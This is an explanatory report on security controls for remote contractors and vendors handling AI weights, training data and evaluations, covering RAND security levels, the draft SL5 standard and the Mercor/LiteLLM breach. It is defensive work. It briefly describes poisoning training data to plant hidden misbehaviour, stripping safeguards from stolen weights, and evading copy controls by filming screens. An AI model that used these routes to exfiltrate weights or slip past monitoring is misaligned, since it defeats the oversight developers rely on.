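# Security controls for contractors who work remotely on AI model weights, training data and evaluation environments

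## The assets, the contractors and the controls

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use contractors as well as their own employees. Contractors write and grade the examples that models learn from, maintain software, and test models for dangerous abilities. Some work directly for the developer, and others work through a vendor, a company that supplies people, data or evaluations and runs its own computer systems. Many contractors work from home, a shared office or another place where the developer does not control who comes in or what is on the desk (an "uncontrolled location" below).

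Security for valuable information usually starts with a building that has a guard at the door, a rule about phones and a network that can only be reached from inside. Remote contractors work outside that building, but some of the protections can still apply to them. Which ones do depends on the asset, what the contractor has to see and the kind of loss the developer fears.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy, enough computing power and some knowledge of the model's design can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less for a finished model to process about 750 words. These figures are old, but someone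 who steals the weights still avoids the cost of training.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warns that anyone who holds a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour. The paper is about models whose developers publish the weights deliberately, but a thief can do the same with stolen weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares an open-weight model to a helper that people can take home and use as they like. The developer also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports on models from Meta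 and Mistral.

Model weights are easier to protect because they are very large, on the order of terabytes for a frontier model, and because few people need a copy. Most work with a model goes through an interface that doesn't give access to the file. Sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 22 hours, while sending a page of text takes less than a millisecond.

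Training data is the material a model learns from. RAND left it out of its study partly because much of it comes from the public internet. For contractors, the training data that matters is the tasks they receive, the grading instructions, the answers and the grades. These texts are short, and a competitor who reads them learns which abilities a developer is trying to build and what it counts as a good answer. The closest published analysis, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers a related asset, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. It found that this know-how is hard to centralise because it sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The same is plausibly true of grading instructions. Anyone who can write to training data can also corrupt it,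 e.g. by planting examples that teach the model a hidden misbehaviour.

An evaluation environment consists of the test questions, software and isolated computers that a developer or outside body uses to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. If the questions leak into training material, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers before, and someone has to write a new test. The environment may also contain a version of the model without built-in safeguards, which would be a more serious loss. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at frontier developers, lists these "helpful-only" versions among the models used inside the companies, and safety testers commonly need them. An outsider who stole access to such an environment could use the model in its least restrained form, even without copying the weights.

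### The contractors

Annotators and subject experts write tasks, answer them, or judge a model's answers. For example, a chemist may grade explanations of a reaction, and a programmer may correct code. They must read the instructions and the task, and usually the model's output, but they don't need the weights. Their access still carries risk because many of them converse with a model in order to grade it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which the company disclosed this gap in filtering on its human feedback platforms. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It also admitted that its previous risk report had not treated those platforms as a risk surface, and it changed its assessment for February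 from "very low" to "low".

Contract engineers write and maintain the code a developer uses to train and serve its models. They need source code, passwords or keys for internal systems, and time on the computing clusters. Some work on machines that hold weights, but they seldom need a personal copy. However, Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

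Vendors' platform staff are easy to overlook because they don't do AI work themselves. They repair the database, answer support requests and run the website where annotators receive tasks. An annotator sees a queue of tasks, but an administrator's account may be able to open every customer's tasks. RAND therefore lists vendors with access to information as a separate attack route.

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a frontier model's capabilities, safety properties or security posture by an organisation separate from the developer. The access evaluators need depends on the question they are asking. With black-box access, they send prompts and see only the model's outputs, which is enough to find out whether it will explain how to make a poison. Grey-box access lets them see or change some of the model's internals, for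 example by reading the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. White-box access gives them the weights and full documentation. Of the contractors described here, only white-box evaluators and some engineers have a work-related reason to access the weights.

### The threats

A dishonest contractor misuses legitimate access, so a strong password doesn't prevent the misuse because the contractor already knows it. RAND's catalogue of 38 attack routes includes several ways this threat can arise: bribery, extortion, and placing someone in a job for the purpose.

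An outsider may instead take over an honest contractor's account or device. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which started on an employee's personal computer through a flaw in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years. A background check on the employee would not have prevented the breach. The two threats overlap once an intruder has a contractor's account, because the intruder then looks to the system like the contractor. RAND notes that measures against insiders also hinder attackers who pose as them.

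Sensitive information can leak through honest mistakes, without an attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two such mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026. A wrongly configured content management system released information about Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, earlier than the company intended, and later that month the company exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. The essay does not attribute either mistake to contractors, but a contractor who pastes a test question into a public chatbot or discusses a task on a forum makes the same kind of mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard careless talk by employees as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

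A vendor can be breached even when everyone on the developer's side has behaved correctly. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems finds the work of many contractors in one place, possibly for several developers, as the breach of Mercor, a supplier of experts to AI companies, showed. An incident can also fall into more than one class. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a third-party contractor.

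### The controls

A physical control limits who and what can be near an asset or a screen that shows it, such as an office door that opens only with a badge. A site's doors, guards and device rules together make up its physical perimeter. A logical access control is a software rule about what each account may do. For example, a grader may be able to open only the tasks in her own project. RAND's controls for model weights include two of this kind, encryption and role-based permissions. Monitoring records activity without allowing or blocking it, and flags anything unusual, such as when an account that normally opens twenty files a day opens two thousand.

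When work moves to an uncontrolled location, each of these controls is preserved, replaced or lost. A control is *preserved* if it has the same effect wherever the person works. The grader's permissions are preserved, for example, because the server still applies them. A control is *replaced* if another measure gives part of its effect. A contractor at home does not pass a badge check, but a camera check at login can give some assurance about who is there. A control is *lost* if no other measure gives any of its effect. For example, RAND recommends frequent sweeps of sensitive premises for unauthorised devices, but a developer cannot sweep a home it has no right to enter. These three categories are this report's own and do not come from a published standard.

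The same control can belong to different classes depending on the asset and the threat. A cap on how fast data may leave a network seriously hinders someone stealing terabytes of weights but not someone stealing a paragraph of text. A camera check at login may stop a stranger with a stolen password, but a dishonest contractor will pass it.

### Security levels

How much security is enough depends on who the attackers are. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, each by the attackers a system could probably withstand. It drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

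| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Measures that bear on remote work |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, strict remote-work policies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces to the weights that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
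| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | Ban on devices near the weights, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The security levels are meant to stop attackers of widely differing capability. For example, RAND's announcement of the study (2024) put the chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software at under 20 percent for an amateur and over 80 percent for the best-resourced state. For contractors, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most because SL2 does not address insiders at all. A system can meet every SL2 measure and still have no protection against a dishonest person with a valid account. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was not yet achievable.

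RAND's experts agreed fairly well on the lower security levels and much less on the higher ones. One dispute directly affects the hiring of outside engineers. Some experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, e.g. to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the conflict by letting people work with the weights through interfaces so narrow that they cannot copy them, which, if this works, makes the number of people less important.

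The benchmarks were guidance, not a compliance regime. RAND has since defined the third level more exactly. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. RAND's researchers believe a developer can introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. The benchmarks and controls all concern weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel five-level scale for know-how and point out that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how. A developer's level for weights is therefore poor evidence of how well it guards the texts that annotators read.

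*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to specify the top of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, which produced it, is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning that it lists only what a developer must add to or change in that catalogue. The task force wants to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

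In the draft, systems that handle the weights directly sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues allow remote work locations, by which they mean sites such as an office in San Francisco, built to an applicable subset of the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. Every point of access to the network must be inside such a facility, so a contractor's home could not qualify.

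The draft is a proposal and does not describe current practice. Its acknowledgments list senior security staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply they endorse the whole draft. One of its open questions is whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the effort, states on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. In its May 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years.

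### The level developers have reached

Public evidence on the security levels developers have reached consists of outsiders' estimates and companies' accounts of themselves. In May 2025, Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. She said this was her own estimate. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3. It added that some of Anthropic's measures come closer to SL4, and that OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

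In 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. ASL-3 is a tier on the company's own scale and is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. The controls included a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, and preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control, so it may well not cover a skilled contractor who turns dishonest. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, contends that the company probably did not meet even the narrowed standard, which still covered corporate espionage teams. The third version of Anthropic's policy, from 2026, seems to reverse the narrowing.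 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that security must now cover insider threats. It also reports that Anthropic, with a reference to SL4, recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, though this recommendation is not evidence that such controls exist.

SL3 is a reasonable working assumption for the leading developers, but nobody outside them can confirm it from the public record. Anthropic removes details of its current protections from its public roadmap to avoid informing attackers, and shows the full text to its full-time employees, its board and its oversight trust. Independent scorecards do not provide the missing information either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, but none of the indicators is named for the security of weights.

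## Vendors between the developer and the contractor

Many annotators work through a vendor such as Mercor, Scale AI or Surge AI and never log in to a developer's systems. The developer's instructions reach them through computers that the vendor runs.

### The path of one task

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at reviewing leases and hires a vendor to find lawyers who will write practice questions. The developer's staff first write a specification that describes what the lawyers should ask and what makes an answer good or bad, and includes a few graded samples.

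| Step | Who then holds a copy | Whose controls apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the specification | The developer | The developer's |
| A manager at the vendor turns it into instructions | The vendor, and the companies behind its messaging and document tools | The vendor's settings, and each tool company's own security |
| A lawyer opens the task at home | Her computer, at least while the page is open | The vendor's up to the login, then whatever protects her computer and her room |
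| A second lawyer checks her answer | Another home computer | The vendor's up to the login, then the second lawyer's own |
| The vendor delivers the finished item | The developer, and still the vendor | The developer's for its own copy, the vendor's for the rest |

Much of the copying happens in ordinary office software. Mercor's help centre lists Slack, Airtable and Notion (for messages, tables and shared notes) among its project tools, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. A paragraph of grading advice could be stored with three more companies before any lawyer reviews it. These copies remain after the work is delivered. The vendor may want to keep the item in case of a dispute over pay or quality, and its backups may retain it for longer than intended.

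The developer's access rules apply only while the specification stays on its own servers. After the handover, they are replaced by a contract in which the vendor promises to limit who can read the text, and the developer mostly has to take the vendor's word for it. The vendor's servers are also a more attractive target than the lawyer's computer because they hold everyone's tasks.

Some developers avoid part of this by having the lawyer log in to a platform that the developer runs. The vendor finds, vets and pays her, but the task text doesn't have to pass through the vendor's database.

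### Documents that anyone with the link could open

A vendor can leak confidential text without being hacked. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, then one of the largest annotation vendors, kept instructions for its clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents about work for Google, Meta and xAI, including some manuals that Google had marked confidential. Other files contained contractors' names and private email addresses, with notes on whom Scale suspected of cheating. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, and so could have changed what annotators rewarded. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it managed.

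A month later the same outlet found an open spreadsheet at Surge AI, a competitor. It listed the websites that people helping to refine Anthropic's Claude could use as sources and those they had to avoid. Anthropic told the outlet that it had not known about the list. Vendors create their own working documents during a project, and a client cannot ask a vendor to protect or delete a file it doesn't know exists.

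Sharing files through one link that needs no login saves a vendor a lot of administration, because contractors join and leave within weeks and use private email accounts. But the link removes the logical access control altogether, and with it most of the record of who has read the file. The vendor can restore both remotely by requiring each reader to log in.

### How attackers reached Mercor

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The attack that reached Mercor in the spring of 2026 began at a supplier to one of its suppliers.

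Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's team used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already tampered with, in the automated process that builds and publishes each new version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses that made this so damaging. The process did not hold Trivy to a fixed, known version. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were long-lived and were stored where a program in the process could read them. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could take those credentials even though it did not need them.

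The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python software. Security researchers attribute the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then sent them to a web domain resembling LiteLLM's.

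Reports disagree about the release date. The Next Web gives March 27, as does an early lawsuit it covers. LiteLLM puts the release at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and was adding advice for affected users on March 25, so March 27 cannot be right. News of a similar attack on another package, telnyx, came out on March 27, which may explain the confusion.

The accounts also conflict on how long the poisoned versions stayed available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and most of the press repeated that. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable, partly because PyPI carried out the quarantine and partly because the longer period fits the download count better. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, and that 40 to 50 percent of installations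 fetch the newest version. To reach 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes, the poisoned versions alone would have needed nearly 3,000 a minute. Over two and a half hours, they would have needed about 780 a minute, which is consistent with PyPI's estimates.

Nobody has a firm count of the victims. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated.

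In the last step, the attackers reportedly entered Mercor with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that links computers in different places into one private network. Hartman (2026) repeats this claim in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* without confirming it. If it is right, Mercor's network let them in because the credential was valid. Hartman also cites the security company Wiz, which found that the group tests stolen keys automatically and starts exploring a victim's cloud systems within 24 hours of finding one that works. A vendor that takes a week to replace its keys would therefore be too slow to keep the group out.

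PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the poisoned versions, which were available for less than three hours. Locking software to exact, checked versions has a similar effect, and LiteLLM says that customers who ran its official packaged image were unaffected because the image locked its versions this way. These settings work as well on a contract engineer's laptop at home as on a server, if someone can enforce them there. They may also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing a cooldown with a scanner that lets such fixes through.

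### What the attackers took

Mercor confirmed on March 31 that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, and said that it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the gang claimed up to four terabytes, and that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claim. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes.

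The larger claim breaks down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The Next Web implies at one point that Mercor itself found a loss of four terabytes, but it traces the figures to the hackers and to court filings, which draw on press reports. Lapsus$ published samples that, according to Nolan, appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The samples are fair evidence that the gang held real data, but Mercor has provided no evidence of how much.

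Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25, told affected experts that the investigation was complete and offered them free credit monitoring. In a statement on its website, covered in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, the company said that the breach had involved sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. This may well be compatible with the lawsuit's figure of more than 40,000 people, which is less than one percent of five million, though the company's wording sounds much milder.

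The developers were more worried about their own material. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by WIRED, wrote that the breach may have revealed how several companies select and label data and plan their training. Halborn's *Explained The Mercor Hack April 2026* treats a leak of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic data as fact and warns that attackers could use it to corrupt training data. It also describes how information from the breach reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos Preview. Mercor maintains that the effect on clients was limited because many work on their own platforms. It shared its findings with each client privately, so outsiders can't check this claim.

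Meta reacted most strongly, pausing its work with Mercor indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed the pause in April, and Teiss later reported that Meta had ended the relationship after a security review. OpenAI investigated without stopping its projects. Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure by April 4, although The Next Web's summary says the breach triggered an investigation there. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which also relays WIRED's reporting, adds that other major developers were reconsidering their work with Mercor.

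### The lawsuits

On April 1 Lisa Gill filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, alleging that Mercor's weak security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. By April 23 Mercor faced at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The most detailed allegations come from *Ananthula v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed on April 21. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of the law firms that brought the case, alleges the theft of recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background-check files, tax and bank details, and screenshots that the monitoring program Insightful took on contractors' own devices. Facial biometrics can't be replaced the way a stolen password can. The screenshots could also harm clients, because they may show the tasks contractors were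 working on.

Plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of passing monitoring data to clients and of training AI models on interview recordings without proper notice. Mercor denies the claims, calls them speculative and says it complies with all relevant laws. Hausfeld has an interest in presenting the loss as large, and its page describes allegations that no court had tested when the plaintiffs filed.

### Reducing what a vendor can lose

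Developers can reduce what a breach of a vendor exposes by limiting what the vendor holds. They can do this in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much they would have helped against a breach like Mercor's.

One option is to split a project among a vendor's annotators, which limits what a dishonest annotator can collect because each person sees a few tasks and not the whole plan. This does little against an intruder with an administrator's account. A developer can also divide the work among several vendors, but that can increase the risk of a breach. Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. With one vendor, the developer has a 5 percent chance of having every task exposed. With four, it has about a 19 percent chance that at least one vendor is breached, though each breach exposes only a quarter of the tasks. However, all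 four vendors probably need the same grading instructions, so using four nearly quadruples the chance that those instructions are exposed, without reducing the damage if they are.

A vendor can easily hide the client's name from its contractors. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* reports that Mercor does not tell its experts whose model they are training, and presents this as mistreatment of the workers. The practice has some security value, since a contractor who gossips about a task cannot say whose it is. But the vendor's contracts and invoices name the client, so a thief with access to the vendor's files still learns it. A contractor who converses with the model may also recognise it or get it to name its maker.

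Removing personal data protects people more than it protects the developer's methods. If a task uses real conversations, the developer can strip out names and addresses before sending them. The vendor can likewise check a passport once, keep the result and delete the scan. By Lapsus$'s count, interviews and identity documents made up roughly 70 percent of the stolen data. Deleting them would have spared many contractors a lot of worry but left the grading instructions just as exposed.

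Short retention periods limit how much any thief can steal from a vendor. A vendor that has worked at a steady pace for three years and deletes each task after 30 days holds about 3 percent of the data it would otherwise have. Deletion has to include chat messages, shared notes and backups, where it is most likely to fail. Tax rules, pay disputes and lawsuits may require a vendor to keep some records.

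Keeping the task on the developer's own platform makes the most difference. The developer's permissions and logs then apply all the way to the contractor's screen, and someone who breaks into the vendor's database gets names and payment records but no tasks. Mercor's statement about limited client impact supports this, though the company has an interest in repairing its reputation. The developer also takes on new risks, because it has to let large numbers of outsiders log in to its own system and has to monitor that system. Anthropic admitted that it had not treated its own system as a source of risk until 2026. The benefit is also smaller if the vendor's managers keep discussing the tasks in the vendor's Slack.

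### What a contract can pass down

Once a vendor holds a copy, the developer depends on its contract with the vendor. Such contracts are mostly private, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows what the usual clauses look like. A company that processes personal data for a client must allow the client to audit it, must tell the client of a personal data breach "without undue delay", and may bring in a subcontractor only with the client's written authorisation and on the same data protection terms. These duties cover only personal data, so a developer that wants them to cover its grading instructions has to negotiate them.

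A right to audit lets the developer, or an inspector it sends, examine the vendor's settings, logs and deletion records. An audit could have found the open documents at Scale AI in an afternoon. The right rarely extends to contractors' homes, and a vendor with many clients may give them all the same report instead of letting each one inspect.

Notice of a breach helps only if it comes early, since the client may have keys to replace and test questions to withdraw. Mercor confirmed the incident publicly a week after the poisoned release, emailed its experts in early April, and sent the notice with its findings about three months after the attack. Three months may be normal for a forensic investigation, but the attackers needed about a day, so a clause that counts the notice deadline from the end of the investigation would be nearly useless to a client. The developer should insist on being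 told when the vendor first suspects a breach.

Rules for subcontractors are meant to keep a vendor's duties from being lost when other companies do part of its work. They suit the companies that host a vendor's messages and notes, because those companies sign contracts, but they suit free software badly. Anybody can install LiteLLM from PyPI without signing anything, and LiteLLM in turn relied on Trivy, so a clause about subcontractors might not have covered either. Requiring the vendor to lock its software to fixed versions and wait a few days before updating would do more good. A confidentiality agreement with an individual contractor may deter her from posting confidential text and allows a claim for damages if she does, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

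### What a security certificate proves

Since few clients can inspect every vendor, many ask for a certificate. The two common ones are SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A "Type 1" SOC 2 report assesses the design of the controls at one point in time, while a "Type 2" report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. For both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the company decides which of its systems the audit will cover, so a vendor could hold a valid certificate for its payroll system while its annotators read instructions from a link anyone can open.

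A worse possibility is that the evidence for such an audit is false and the auditor approves it anyway. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing these audits, of supplying invented evidence, including records of board meetings that never took place, and of relying on auditors who approved whatever they received. The writer claimed to work for a former client of Delve. Delve called the accusations misleading and said that it offers templates and software, while independent auditors issue the final reports. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve. One of the proposed class actions over the Mercor breach accuses Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*.

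Whether the accusations are true may not matter much for the value of certificates. LiteLLM's weaknesses were a scanner that wasn't pinned to a specific version and publishing credentials kept in the wrong place. The SOC 2 criteria require control over access and software changes in general terms, but they don't require a company to pin its scanner's version. A conscientious auditor could have approved LiteLLM and missed both weaknesses. An honest certificate does show that somebody independent has looked at a defined set of systems and found policies in place, which is enough to weed out vendors that have never thought about security. A developer that wants more has to read the full report, check that it covers the platform where annotators work, look at the exceptions the auditor noted, and then ask specific questions about links, keys and updates, based on the failures described in this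 section.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules impose security duties on developers of the most capable models. All three were written to address theft or misuse of the model, and they cover contractors and training data unevenly.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and take measures to match. The measures listed in the Code mostly concern unreleased weights, and include encryption, a register of the devices and places that hold the weights, and limits on physical access. The Code also calls for background checks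 on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access. These checks may apply to a contract engineer, but they do not apply to a lawyer who writes questions about leases.

The Code mentions training data as something an insider might corrupt, and its list of measures includes checking the data for signs of tampering. Those checks could catch an annotator who plants harmful examples, but they don't keep grading instructions secret. Signatories may choose other measures that achieve the same objectives, so the list is closer to a default than to a fixed minimum.

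California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That wording covers a contractor who tries to copy weights, whether the developer counts him as internal or external. The law does not require any particular control, and this clause does not cover training data, instructions or test questions. Developers must report the theft of weights under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, but not contractors, who may be the first to notice that a vendor is careless.

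New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the focus on unreleased weights, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. A vendor that only supplies annotators is not a frontier developer under either law and has no duties of its own there.

A breach like Mercor's would therefore probably not have to be reported under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if the thieves had taken every client's grading instructions. Signatories to the EU Code are asked to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, normally within five days, but a developer could argue that a vendor's documents are not part of the model. The laws that did apply to Mercor protect the experts' personal data. A developer that wants to protect its instructions has to do so through its contract with the vendor, or keep them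 on its own platform.

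## What walls, doors and guards do, and what can stand in for them

Even when a task never leaves the developer's platform, it appears on a screen in a room. The developer or its vendor decides who can enter an office and what they can bring, but at home those decisions belong to the contractor and anyone else who lives there.

### The jobs of a perimeter

A physical perimeter does several jobs at once, and some of them survive the move to a home better than others.

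The most obvious purpose of walls and doors is to keep strangers away from the screen. In an office with badge doors, only colleagues can read over an annotator's shoulder, and they have probably signed the same confidentiality agreement. When she works at home, her partner, her flatmates and their guests can all walk past. She can close the door, set the screen to lock after a minute, and fit a privacy filter, a plastic sheet that makes the display look dark from the side. If she uses them, these measures replace much of the office's protection against casual looking, but they don't stop her from inviting a friend to look.

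Keeping out phones and cameras is much harder. Offices that handle confidential material often make staff leave their phones in lockers. A developer can put the same rule in a home worker's contract, but nobody is there to check, and other people in the house may have phones too. The only substitute is software that watches through the contractor's webcam, which restores a little of this control.

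Photographing a screen gets around most software controls on copying. The contractor is allowed to open the task, so the server records an ordinary page view and nothing unusual crosses the network. Someone could photograph a 40-page grading manual in about five minutes, and a phone can turn the pictures back into text. Weights are much harder to steal this way. A screen filled with 5,000 characters can show about 2,500 bytes, so one terabyte would take 400 million photographs, or nearly 13 years at one a second. An engineer who could run his own software that can read the weights could copy them far more quickly by displaying them as dense patterns and filming the screen. The size of the weights therefore protects them best when contractors cannot run such software.

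A developer can discourage photographs by displaying the reader's account name faintly across each page, which may help trace a leak. It can also show one task at a time, so that each photograph captures little. But a contractor can retype the text to remove the mark. They can also remember a good test question, even if they work in a secure office.

Walls and guards also protect the machines. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists direct access to sensitive systems and the planting of portable devices among the physical routes of attack. Where the weights stay in a guarded data centre, this protection is preserved even if the contractor logs in from another continent. Only her laptop is exposed. If a burglar takes it, disk encryption keeps the files unreadable and an administrator can block the account, which replaces most of what a locked office did. Tampering is more difficult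 to deal with. A visitor left alone with the laptop could fit a small device that records every keystroke, and she might never notice. (The hardest case is a contractor who holds the weights on hardware of his own, since he has as much time with it as he likes.)

A secure office also puts a second person in the room, who might notice a colleague holding a phone up to a screen. Dual authorisation can partly replace that person when people work remotely. For example, a server can block the copying of weights until two approved people agree, wherever they are. This suits rare and dangerous commands but not reading, because nobody can approve every glance at a task. Annotators at home mostly read, so dual authorisation doesn't replace the second person for them.

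Finally, a perimeter can block eavesdropping. Walls muffle conversations, and metal shielding stops the faint radio signals from screens and cables, which a well-equipped attacker nearby could use to reconstruct data. Engineers call protection against such signals TEMPEST, after an American government programme. A contractor at home can wear headphones, so that a neighbour or a smart speaker picks up only her side of a call. She has no substitute for the shielding, but an ordinary office doesn't have any either. An annotator who moves from such an office to her kitchen loses some protection against being overheard but none against radio interception. Even for data centres, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such signals outside classified settings, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). An attacker who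 wanted the annotator's grading instructions would probably find it cheaper to bribe somebody than to intercept radio signals.

### Red Zones in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard describes a perimeter that does all of these jobs. Thiergart and colleagues base it on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the American intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. The draft divides sites into Red Zones, where staff may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Both zones can be in the same building.

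Someone arriving for work first passes the outer layers, such as a fence and the building's access checks. At the Red Zone she enters a small space between two interlocking doors, where she has to prove her identity in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind her. The identity checks also make a borrowed badge much less useful.

Two authorised people must be present inside a Red Zone at all times. Only staff with the highest of five levels of company vetting may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including people one level below and vendors' staff, needs a continuous escort from the top level, and the site logs everything they do. A contractor could therefore work in a Red Zone, but each hour of her work would also take an hour of a highly vetted employee's time, unless one escort can watch several people.

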